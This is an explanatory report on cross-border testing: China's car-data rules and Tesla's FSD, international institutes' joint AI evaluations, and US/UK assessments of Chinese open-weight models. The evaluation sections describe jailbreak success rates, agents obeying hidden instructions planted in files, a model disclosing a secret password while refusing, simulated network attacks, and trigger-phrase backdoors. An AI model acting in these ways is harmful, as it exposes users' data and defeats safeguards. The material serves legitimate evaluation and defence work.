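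The changes probably help testing more than training. A foreign company might collect 500 hours of footage with ten cars, blur the faces and plates, avoid sensitive places and stay below every volume limit. That could make a useful test set, though it would be far too little to train a driving system. The company would still need clearance under the mapping rules, and the guidelines prohibit splitting a large collection into small batches for export.

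### Tesla between two governments

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would store its Chinese cars' data in China and completed a data centre in Shanghai that October, according to the timeline in 新浪汽车's *等了五年迎关键进展* (2026). Global China EV describes the data centre as one of several compliance steps Tesla had to take before offering FSD there.

Storing the data locally met China's requirements but left Tesla's engineers without Chinese video to train on. On an earnings call in January 2025, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company was "in a bind". He said China did not let Tesla send training video abroad and the United States restricted AI training in China, according to Semafor's *Tesla ‘in a bind’ over China plans as earnings disappoint* (2025). Musk didn't name the American rule, but he may have meant the export controls on advanced AI chips.

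Tesla therefore trained its driving software on substitutes for Chinese road data. It used public internet videos of Chinese streets to teach the software about signs and traffic rules, and it built Chinese bus lanes into a simulator, according to the call transcript in Fortune (2025). Musk called the bus lanes one of the biggest challenges in China, because cars may use them only at certain hours and a mistake brings an automatic fine.

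Tesla launched a less advanced version of FSD in China in February 2025, but soon suspended the rollout while it waited for regulatory approval. A year later, Electrek reported that the company had a training centre in China. The South China Morning Post described local training as part of Tesla's push for approval. It is unclear how this fits with the American restriction Musk had described. Lambert (2026) writes in *Tesla denies rumors it's abandoning 'Full Self-Driving' push in China* that in August 2026 Tesla denied rumours that it had closed the Shanghai data centre and reported the rumours to the police.

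The approvals have been confusing. In May 2026 Tesla listed China among the countries where FSD was available, but *Tesla's full-blown FSD version not available in China* (Ma, 2026) cited sources who said the full version still lacked approval. At the regulators' request, Tesla now calls the system Tesla Assisted Driving in China.

On 4 December 2026 Tesla announced an upgrade that lets some models handle city junctions and respond to pedestrians and cyclists. Until then, its Chinese customers had been limited to assisted driving on highways. 新浪汽车 calls the decision behind the upgrade a "partial approval" and notes that the system is still Level 2. Musk said full approval would probably come that month, but he has set and missed such targets since 2024.

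### Testing under the same rules

Musk's complaint was about training. The written rules for testing are nearly the same, and the guidelines explicitly include data used to validate driving software, but testing is much easier to do locally. Tesla can put a new version in a car in Chengdu, have a test driver count their interventions, and store the footage in Shanghai. In June 2026, 新浪汽车's *突发!特斯拉官宣 FSD 自动驾驶进入中国* (2026) reported that the company was hiring test staff in at least nine Chinese cities. Running a finished model also takes far less computing power than training one, so limits on chips matter less.

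Tesla can probably send the number of interventions per thousand kilometres to California without difficulty, since it contains no information about any particular place. But engineers there can't watch the clip that shows why an intervention happened unless the company has cleared it for export. The organisers of the brain-tumour challenge could seldom see the scans behind a poor score, but Tesla can employ engineers in Shanghai to watch the clips. The engineers in California then have to rely on their colleagues' descriptions.

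Tesla's substitutes for Chinese training video, internet videos and simulation, would be even less satisfactory for testing than for training. Internet videos come from other cameras and lack the steering and pedal data that show what the driver decided to do. A simulator contains only the hazards its builders thought of. If the system was also trained in that simulator, a high score may mean only that it has learned the simulator.

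### The American rule on Chinese cars

The United States, in turn, restricts driving software from China. A Commerce Department rule of January 2025 bans the import and sale of passenger cars with certain software from companies under Chinese or Russian ownership, control or jurisdiction. The rule covers software that connects a car to outside networks and software for automated driving at Level 3 or above. As issued, it applies to software from model year 2027 and to communications hardware from model year 2030. A Chinese Level 2 system does not count as automated driving under the rule, but almost every new car has connectivity software. Carmakers under Chinese control may not sell cars with either kind of software in the United States, even if they build them there.

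The official reasons were that a hostile government could collect data through the cars or take control of them remotely. China's guidelines reflect the same fears. They classify any remote-control command sent abroad for a car in China as important data, however few cars are involved.

China lets a foreign company sell its software once regulators approve it but requires the data to stay in the country, whereas the American rule excludes the supplier and does not regulate where footage is stored. The American rule is therefore harsher for a carmaker that wants to enter the market. Press reports when it was issued said it would also stop Chinese companies from testing self-driving cars on American roads. Caixin Global (2026) lists proposed American legislation on Chinese connected vehicles among the things complicating FSD's progress in China.

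The American rule could also affect Tesla. Its Shanghai subsidiary is a Chinese company, so Level 3 software developed there might count as Chinese and be barred from American cars. That risk and China's limits on exporting algorithms give Tesla a reason to maintain separate Chinese and American systems. If it does, test results for one system would be weak evidence of how the other performs.

European carmakers also face restrictions on moving data in both directions between Europe and China. Geopolitechs gives the example of battery data linked to a vehicle identification number, which can be personal data under the GDPR and therefore hard to send to engineers in China. China and the EU have agreed to set up a working group on car data.

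### How four countries treat vehicles and their data

Chin and colleagues compare China's approach with those of South Korea, Singapore and Britain:

| Country | Testing on roads | Sending data abroad |
|---|---|---|
| China | Permit required; a certified safety officer in Level 2 and 3 test cars | Important data stored at home and exported only with approval |
| South Korea | Temporary permits; a purpose-built test site, K-City | Allowed with safeguards, but the rules for sensor data on foreign servers need clarifying |
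| Singapore | Safety assessment at a national centre before public deployment | Free flow encouraged, with voluntary certification and model contracts |
| Britain | Code of practice for trials; authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as a skilled human driver | Allowed under the British GDPR's transfer rules |

The four countries' engineering rules are much more alike than their data rules. China's standard for the functional safety of car electronics is equivalent to the international one that Britain and Singapore use. Engineers in Shanghai and London could therefore test a braking system in much the same way but be unable to share footage of any failures.

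The study's account of China needs some caution because the Chinese AI company SenseTime funded the work and researchers at a Chinese state-affiliated academy wrote the country report. The study lists opposition to "excessive data localization requirements" among China's principles, which is generous because China requires companies to store important data within the country.

### Security and the cost of unrepresentative roads

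The security case for China's rules is strong where large amounts of footage are tied to exact locations. A single clip of a barracks gate reveals little, but a year of clips from passing cars could show when units leave and which roads they use. Tesla is subject to American law, and the Chinese military reportedly barred its cars from military sites in 2021 because of their cameras. The case is weaker for the rule on competitiveness, which protects an industry more than the public. Chinese carmakers such as BYD expanded their city-driving features while Tesla waited for approval, though that doesn't prove the delay was meant to help them.

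The rules also reduce safety. Suppose an unusual lane marking appears once every 10,000 kilometres on American roads and once every 20 kilometres in a Chinese city, and the software misreads it one time in 50. The software will make this mistake once every 500,000 kilometres in America and once every 1,000 in the Chinese city, so a test on American roads could easily miss the problem.

Local testing can find such errors. The main difficulty is then the time it takes to fix them without sending the footage to the engineers who know the system best. Chinese regulators also have good reason to want evidence from their own roads. Reuters found, according to AsiaOne, that Tesla exaggerated FSD's safety statistics and used them to seek approval in Europe. Until the software improves, the main protection against a misread bus lane is a driver who notices the mistake in time.

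## Joint tests by government institutes, 2024 to 2026

The same language model usually serves users in many countries, so several governments may want to test it. Each would save a lot of work if it could rely on the others' results. In 2024 and 2025, a group of government institutes ran three joint exercises, mainly to learn how closely their results would agree and why they might differ.

### The Network and its members

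The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began in November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the group renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the Network's change of focus to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development".

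Britain became Network Coordinator at the same meeting. It leads the work of turning members' discussions into written guidance, which no member has to follow. Members also have their own aims. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, wrote in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI takes part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

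The American part in the joint tests shrank after the first exercise:

| Exercise | Models | Who ran the tests | American role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States, Britain, Singapore | Joint leader, ran tests |
| February 2025, languages | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Singapore, with repeats by Australia and Japan | Not among the participants in the full report |
| February 2025, cybersecurity | Mistral Large | Britain | Contributed to the analysis |
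| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea | Not among the participants |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two other unnamed models | Britain, the EU, Australia | Not among the participants, but CAISI wrote the version of one benchmark that they used |

Japan AISI's *Evaluation reports for the 2nd and 3rd joint testing exercise* refers to ten participating countries, but the full reports of both exercises name only nine participants. The United States is not among them, and the reports give no reason for its absence. Hersey (2024), in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty*, had asked at the outset whether doubts about the American institute's future would hamper cooperation. The United States stayed in the Network and hosted the San Diego meeting.

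### November 2024: one model in three countries

The first exercise used Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes it as a proof of concept. The institutes chose well-known public benchmarks and accepted that some would be too easy for the model, because they wanted to study the process of joint testing. They did not publish where each institute ran the model, although the report lists hosting and hardware among the choices that can change a score.

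All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Each showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The model scored 96.4% in the United States' test, 94.8% in Britain's and 89.9% in Singapore's. To find out why the scores differed, the teams exchanged their code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to how each team's software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how long a response it allowed. A model can solve a problem correctly and still lose the mark if the software cuts it off or looks for the answer in the wrong place. After the corrections, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

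The teams deliberately varied their prompts on a second benchmark, SQuAD 2.0. SQuAD 2.0 required the model to answer questions about a text and recognise when the text did not contain the answer.

| Institute | Examples shown | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | None | Detailed, with step-by-step reasoning | 82.7 |
| Singapore | Four | Basic | 77.5 |
| Britain | None | Basic | 73.3 |

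The F1 score combines how much of the model's answer is right with how much of the right answer it includes. If a regulation had required a score of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries. None of the three results is wrong, but the American figure is closer to the best the model can do, and the British one is closer to what someone gets from a plain question.

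The American institute also tested the model's general knowledge in fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, the worked examples were all in English, and the members concluded that native speakers should help write future examples.

### February 2025: ten languages and an unpublished French test

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether a model that refuses a harmful request in English also refuses it in Farsi or Telugu. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts or corrected machine translations of them. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its instructions).

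Singapore ran two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in all ten languages. A third model gave a first verdict on each response, and institutes with speakers of the language made the final decision. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the human markers accepted on average 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. They do not say which model was which.

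Safeguards were usually somewhat weaker outside English, by up to about 10 to 15 percentage points. Privacy was an exception, since both models did worse in English than in their best other language. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest. Japan's institute found that attempts to override one model's instructions succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

Australia repeated the Mandarin tests and Japan repeated the Japanese ones, in slightly different computing environments, to see how much the environment affected the results. The report gives no figure for the difference.

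The Network's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) summarises the cybersecurity part of the same exercise. Britain tested Mistral Large on Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking tasks, in English and Korean. It also ran 13,000 prompts from an internal French benchmark, ten times each. France's release of that benchmark to Britain is the clearest case in these exercises of one government sharing its own test material with another. The summary omits the scores and the terms on which France shared the prompts.

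### July 2025: agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that can plan and use tools such as email or a web browser to complete a task. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands.

Singapore led the first, which covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two models 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools so that a mistake could do no real damage. Some tasks were openly malicious, such as creating a fake identity. In others, the request was harmless but a file contained hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. A third group consisted of ordinary requests that were easy to mishandle, such as posting a list of tweets when one of them included a password.

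One of the two models was closed-weight, so Singapore presumably sent it the tasks through an API. Little could have leaked that way, because almost all the tasks came from public benchmarks.

The closed model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the open one 23%. With 156 tasks and a single run, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, so many of the differences between languages could be due to chance.

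The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. In some harmless tasks, an agent that broke down failed the test even though it had done nothing dangerous. In other tasks, incompetence helped agents pass. Canada's institute found that hidden instructions did less harm in Farsi than in English, apparently because the models were worse at carrying them out. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

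Britain led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU's AI Office and Australia, using two open-weight models that the report calls E and F. The benchmarks were Cybench and Intercode, a set of 79 easier hacking tasks. The three institutes first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, then each changed different settings. Institutes from Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the logs.

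In one set of baseline runs, model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and model F solved 56.5%. On Cybench they solved about 10% and 8%. The choice of benchmark affected the success rate more than any setting did. Doubling the number of tokens (pieces of words) a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million, produced almost no extra successes. Removing the tool for running Python programs also made little difference to the scores, because the models ran Python from the command line instead. On Intercode, this workaround increased model E's token use 13-fold and model F's 120-fold.

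### How far this was federated testing

The exercises divided the work roughly as the hospitals did in the brain-tumour challenge. The institutes agreed on the test items and the method, did part of the work in their own countries, and pooled their findings. The cybersecurity strand of July 2025 was closest to the hospitals' approach, since three institutes ran the same benchmarks separately. In the language tests, one institute ran nearly everything and the others supplied the human judgement.

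The hospitals shared little more than scores, whereas the institutes exchanged prompts, code, logs and full responses. The institutes could share this much because very little of the material was sensitive. Most of the models were open-weight, most of the questions were already public, and Singapore put the language datasets online.

The reports attribute the division of labour to language skills and the need to save time, not to data law. Canada's team translated with Microsoft's Bing Translator inside Excel "to maintain data security", but the report does not explain what the team was guarding against or mention any legal requirement.

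### Why results differed

Automated judges were too lenient in most languages. Their most common mistake in the second exercise was to accept a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one French test, the model had to keep the password "Delta012" secret. It refused to reveal the password but disclosed it by adding that the password was not "Delta012", and the judge counted this as a success.

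Japan's figures for 400 prompts in Japanese show how much the choice of grader can matter:

| | Accepted by human markers | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 319 (79.8%) | 359 (89.8%) |
| Model 2 | 370 (92.5%) | 389 (97.3%) |

The judge raised both models' scores and reduced the gap between them from about 13 points to 7.5. An institute that relied on the judge would have thought model 1 considerably safer than one that used human markers would have. In the third exercise, the two judges disagreed with human markers even more often, in about 23% and 28% of cases on average, according to AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

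Human markers were also inconsistent. A French marker and an English one read similar responses about disabling copyright protection, and only the French marker thought the details were specific enough to be harmful. South Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they saw the same response again.

Small changes in wording during translation changed what was being tested. An English prompt asked for help to "forge" someone's handwriting, but the Malay version used a word that means "copy", which sounds much more innocent.

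Some prompts were unsuitable for another country even when translated accurately. One prompt, a request for the text of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, was classed as an attempt to infringe copyright. Eliot died in 1965, and Canada's institute pointed out that the Canadian copyright expired at the start of 2016. In Britain, where copyright lasts for 70 years after the author's death, the poem is still protected. A model that supplies the text should therefore fail the test in Britain but pass it in Canada.

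Temperature controls how random a model's choice of words is. On Intercode, raising it from 0.55 to 1.15 reduced model E's average score by about 39%. Model F was much less sensitive, probably because two of its other settings already limited the randomness. Two models run at the same temperature are therefore not necessarily tested under the same conditions.

The report's analysis shows that model E got worse at higher temperatures, but its list of key findings wrongly attributes the decline to model F. AISI's web summary repeats the mistake, so a tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

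A keyword search of the logs found faults in the testing environment in 40% of model F's failed Intercode attempts and 13% of model E's. In one task, the instructions referred to a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py", and this alone caused four of ten attempts to fail. An automated scan also found problems with internet access in almost all of the roughly 40 hardest tasks. An institute that cuts its test machines off from the internet for security could therefore record a lower score than one that leaves them connected, though a model with internet access may look up the answers.

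### Accepting another country's result

A foreign institute's score is hard to use without the exact model version, the company or computer that hosted it, the prompts, the settings and the grading method. The host can matter because providers may run nominally the same model with different limits on text length, or in a compressed form that is cheaper but less accurate.

One easy check is to rerun a sample of the test. On 200 maths problems, chance would rarely move a score of 95% by more than three points, so that many would probably have been enough to reveal the gap between the Singapore and United States scores. To explain the gap, the institutes would still have needed one another's code and logs.

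With more sensitive models, a developer may forbid testers from sharing transcripts, or a government may classify the transcripts. Two institutes could then have no way to settle a disagreement.

### The guidance of 2026

The Network published its first list of agreed principles in February 2026. AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight, including that evaluators should decide in advance what they are testing for, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the test, include estimates of uncertainty, and consider different languages and cultures.

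The second document, the Network's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), is more useful. It was completed in time for a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, draws heavily on American draft guidance and is intended for outside organisations that test models. It deals directly with the disagreement over SQuAD 2.0. Under its guidance, evaluators comparing models should always use the same graders and scoring rules, but may vary prompts and settings to find out the most each model can do.

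With this freedom, an evaluator might keep adjusting the prompt until it suits the particular questions in the test. The guidance therefore tells evaluators to split the questions into separate groups. As a starting point, they can use 70% to 80% to adjust the prompts and keep the rest for the final score. They should also check an automated judge's verdicts against human ones, keep full logs and record who hosted the model.

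Another recommendation is to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large discrepancy. This is a good way to catch a faulty set-up, but it works less well for a government that wants an independent check on the developer. An unreleased model may also have no published scores.

The guidance does not cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. It also excludes attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, assessments that require specialist expertise, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. These are among the main methods a government would use to judge whether a new model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. The Network plans to work on agents next.

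The February document also left open what evaluators should share. Canada's institute has since proposed a partial answer, which AISI summarises in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Under this proposal, evaluators should explain their aims and methods but withhold sensitive material, such as test questions about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons and successful ways of breaking safeguards. This is sensible advice about what to publish, but the 2026 guidance does not settle whether one government should show the withheld material to another. It also does not commit any member to accept another's results.

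### Common methods without the difficult models

The exercises arguably avoided everything difficult. The first used school maths problems, and later ones relied mainly on open-weight models and public questions. None tested knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, although Singapore's edition of the February 2025 summary names those subjects among the areas where joint work matters most. The same summary warns against using the results to decide whether a model is fit for release. Cybersecurity was the main exception, but even there the institutes mostly used public benchmarks, and they published no scores for the French one.

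There is also a strong case for starting with easy material. Three competent teams gave the same model the same maths test and got scores up to 6.5 points apart. It was much better to discover such differences on a test where the teams could share everything than in a dispute over a dangerous model.

The institutes also learned from each exercise. Before starting the second, they agreed on a common format for the cybersecurity tests, which made the results quicker to review. In the third, they used two automated judges instead of one and kept the judges' verdicts off the main marking sheet to avoid influencing the human markers.

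The exercises have not tested whether these methods work when participants cannot share everything. A harder exercise would have two institutes test the same closed model with private questions and try to reconcile their scores without exchanging transcripts. AISI's account of the Seoul meeting mentions no new joint exercise. More sensitive work has taken place in smaller groups, as in the joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, or between one institute and a developer, as when AISI tests models before release.

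## Chinese open-weight models tested in the United States and Britain

Most of the models in the Network's joint exercises were open-weight, so the institutes could test them without getting the developers' permission or sending them the test questions. This is also true when the developer is in a rival state. In June 2026 the most capable open-weight model was probably Chinese, and American and British government testers could examine it without permission or help from anyone in China.

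CAISI has published most of these tests. It has since changed its name, and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes a similar role in testing commercial systems.

### How a tester runs the model at home

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the clearest account of the procedure. Z.ai, a company founded in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and ran them on its own cloud-based servers. It did not use an API from Z.ai or any other company hosting the model.

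A tester who runs an open-weight model has to make sure it is running properly. CAISI used a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve the same version to its customers. It followed Z.ai's recommended settings and reproduced two of the company's published scores to rule out a faulty set-up. For the maths tests, it also used a prompt that Z.ai supplied, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

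Running the models in the tester's own country removes most of the legal obstacles to cross-border testing. Prompts stay in that country, so the rules on transferring personal data abroad don't apply, and the developer never sees the test questions. The developer has already chosen to release the weights abroad. China's data-export laws don't prevent the testing either, because the tester requests nothing stored in China.

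A test that uses real people's records still needs a lawful basis, and the tester must respect the model's licence. The licence for Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, requires some businesses to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially. According to Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, this requirement applies to companies that sell access to models and have annual revenue above $20 million. A government institute testing the model for itself should not be affected, but a cloud company that sold the institute access to K3 might be.

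Hardware can be a bigger obstacle than the licence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) gives K3's size as 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, one of the chips CAISI used for GLM-5.2, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so just holding the model would take 20 of them. CAISI can rent that many, but few hospitals or university departments could.

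### DeepSeek in 2025 and 2026

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation comparing R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American models on 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

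The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks. The models differed much more in security. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

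CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading claims promoted by the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did. Local testing made this result easier to interpret, because a company's website may use a separate filter to stop its chatbot from discussing topics such as Tiananmen Square. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, notes that CAISI ran the downloaded weights, so the censorship appears to be built into the model itself. In November 2025, CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but much less so in English, Spanish and Arabic.

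In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) tested a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and concluded that it was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results had put it roughly level with models only two months old. The disagreement depends largely on the choice of benchmarks:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 97% | 92% | Public |
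| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 90% | 91% | Public |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 74% | 79% | Public |
| PortBench (software) | 44% | 60% | Held by CAISI |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | Not public |

DeepSeek did much worse on unpublished questions, which it could not have seen, than on public ones. Its training data may have included some of the public questions, or the unpublished ones may require skills it lacks. The finding depended on having unpublished questions, and CAISI could keep them private by running the model in the United States.

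To estimate the eight-month gap, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values that best fit all the results. The chance that a model solves a task is then

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI scores each model's ability on a scale where a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800. That 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so on a task that DeepSeek V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

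The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability at everything. Opus 4.6 scores 999 points on this scale, well ahead of DeepSeek V4, yet DeepSeek V4 did better on all three maths benchmarks. The eight-month figure therefore averages very different gaps and would change with a different mix of tests.

### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, Britain's AISI and the United States' CAISI released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). According to Just Security, it was AISI's first standalone assessment of a Chinese model.

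The institutes used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, has 41 tasks that measure how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network in which an attack requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Most capable American models |
|---|---|---|---|
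| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | Significantly higher |
| ExploitBench tasks with the most severe outcome | 0 of 41 | Not stated | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed in the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | 1 in 10 attempts | Not stated | 6 and 7 in 10 attempts |

Kimi K3 was a clear advance over GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model for cyber tasks. The size of its lead is less certain. CAISI had reported a score of 21.4% for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench earlier that month, but the joint assessment lists 24% without explaining the increase, which is about a third as large as Kimi K3's lead.

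One complete attack in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The simulated network also had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

### Where Kimi K3 ran

The institutes published the assessment four days before the weights were due to be released, so they could not have waited to download them. They do not say who hosted the model or where, only that "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup" led them to run a selective set of tests.

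Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* notes that Moonshot sells access to Kimi K3 through its own API. The institutes may have used that API, another company's service or an early copy of the weights. CAISI had run a much wider range of tests on GLM-5.2 using its own servers, so the limited set of tests on Kimi K3 suggests that the institutes did not fully control the arrangement.

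Where the model ran matters because the assessment used both public and private benchmarks. If it ran on Moonshot's machines, the company received every prompt, including whatever the model saw as it worked through the simulated network. If the institutes had their own copy of the weights, no data needed to leave their premises. A reader can't tell from the published account which happened, even though the Network told evaluators in guidance that same month to record who hosted a model.

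Moonshot later published the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institutes could then have run the full set of tests in their own countries, but the assessment's 12 August update still describes the results as preliminary.

A test after publication is easier to arrange, but it comes too late to influence the release. UK AISI points out that a developer cannot recall published weights, and that users can remove the safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. The days between a model's launch and the publication of its weights are therefore valuable for testing. In August 2026, Z.ai used this interval to test and strengthen the safeguards of its next model, GLM-5.3, delaying the weights for two weeks, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).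 But an outsider can test a model during such a delay only with the developer's cooperation or by sending prompts to its service.

Japan's institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October, two months after the weights came out. The institute found that the model was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

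### The app that regulators acted against

Most people who use a Chinese model do so through an app or a website rather than by running the weights themselves. Testing downloaded weights doesn't show what the company does with these users' messages.

DeepSeek's privacy policy said that it stored users' data in China, a country for which the EU has no adequacy decision. On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. In June 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content, arguing that DeepSeek had not shown that Germans' data would be protected in China to a standard equivalent to the EU's.

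DeepSeek suspended new downloads in South Korea in February 2025. In April the country's privacy regulator announced that the company had sent personal data to firms in China and the United States without users' consent. This included the text of prompts, sent to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had stopped sending the prompts, and downloads resumed that month.

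The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made a broader accusation in *DeepSeek Unmasked* (2025), that the app "siphons data back" to China. The committee exists to counter the party, so the regulators' findings are better evidence.

None of these actions stopped anyone from using the weights. A company in Milan could download R1 and run it on its own server without sending any messages to DeepSeek in Hangzhou. The regulators read policies, questioned DeepSeek and traced where data went to get evidence that benchmark scores could not have provided.

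Running a model locally does not remove every risk to data. Weights can't open a network connection by themselves, but they may come with software that can, and an agent with internet access can send information out. In principle, a developer could also train a model to misbehave only when a prompt contains a particular phrase, which a test would miss unless it included that phrase. Cutting the machine off from the internet protects the data during the test, but it doesn't show how the model would behave once connected.

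The hosted version may also behave differently from the weights. A company can filter its service's inputs and outputs, add hidden instructions or update the model without notice. In a paper on R1 published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and said its risk-control system made the model considerably safer. CAISI's tests of the weights would not have included that system. CAISI acknowledges in its GLM-5.2 report that tests through the developers' APIs might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

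An institute could compare the downloaded model with the hosted one by putting the same questions to both. It would have to use public questions and invented personal details.

### Whether CAISI is partial

CAISI is part of a government that regards China as an adversary. When it published the DeepSeek evaluation, the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report clearly showed that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". Under the administration's AI Action Plan, CAISI is supposed to look for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems, so it measured how often models repeat the Chinese government's claims. Its announcement mentions no similar test for the American government's claims.

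The evidence for bias in the scores themselves is much weaker. CAISI committed to its overall set of benchmarks before testing DeepSeek V4, so it could not drop the ones on which the Chinese model did well. It also published results that favored Chinese models. In 2025 it reported that an American model of similar ability cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks. In July it reported that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2.

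Published weights also let critics check much of the work. A laboratory in Beijing or Paris can download the same model, run the same public benchmarks and publish any discrepancy. It can't check the results on private benchmarks such as PortBench, and those are where DeepSeek V4 looked worst. CAISI could lend the private questions to an institute in a third country, though this would risk a leak.

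Politics may have more influence on which results come out and when. A former State Department official wrote in Just Security that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The article calls for restrictions on Chinese models and argues that joint assessments with allies would make it harder for Beijing to dismiss such restrictions as protectionism. This is a reasonable argument for involving Britain, but it also gives Chinese developers grounds to suspect that the tests are meant to justify a ban.

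### Open and closed models under different conditions

The Kimi K3 assessment compared models under different conditions. The institutes tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched off. These safeguards are separate programs that check prompts and answers, and they are active in the public versions. Woodward and Rogoyski add the caveat that Kimi K3's overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone, while the other models' scores are based on more tasks.

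Switching off the safeguards makes sense if the aim is to measure the models' capability, because a filter that blocks half the tasks would make a strong model look weak. Switching them off probably did not put the Chinese models at a disadvantage, since Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks on which CAISI checked for refusals.

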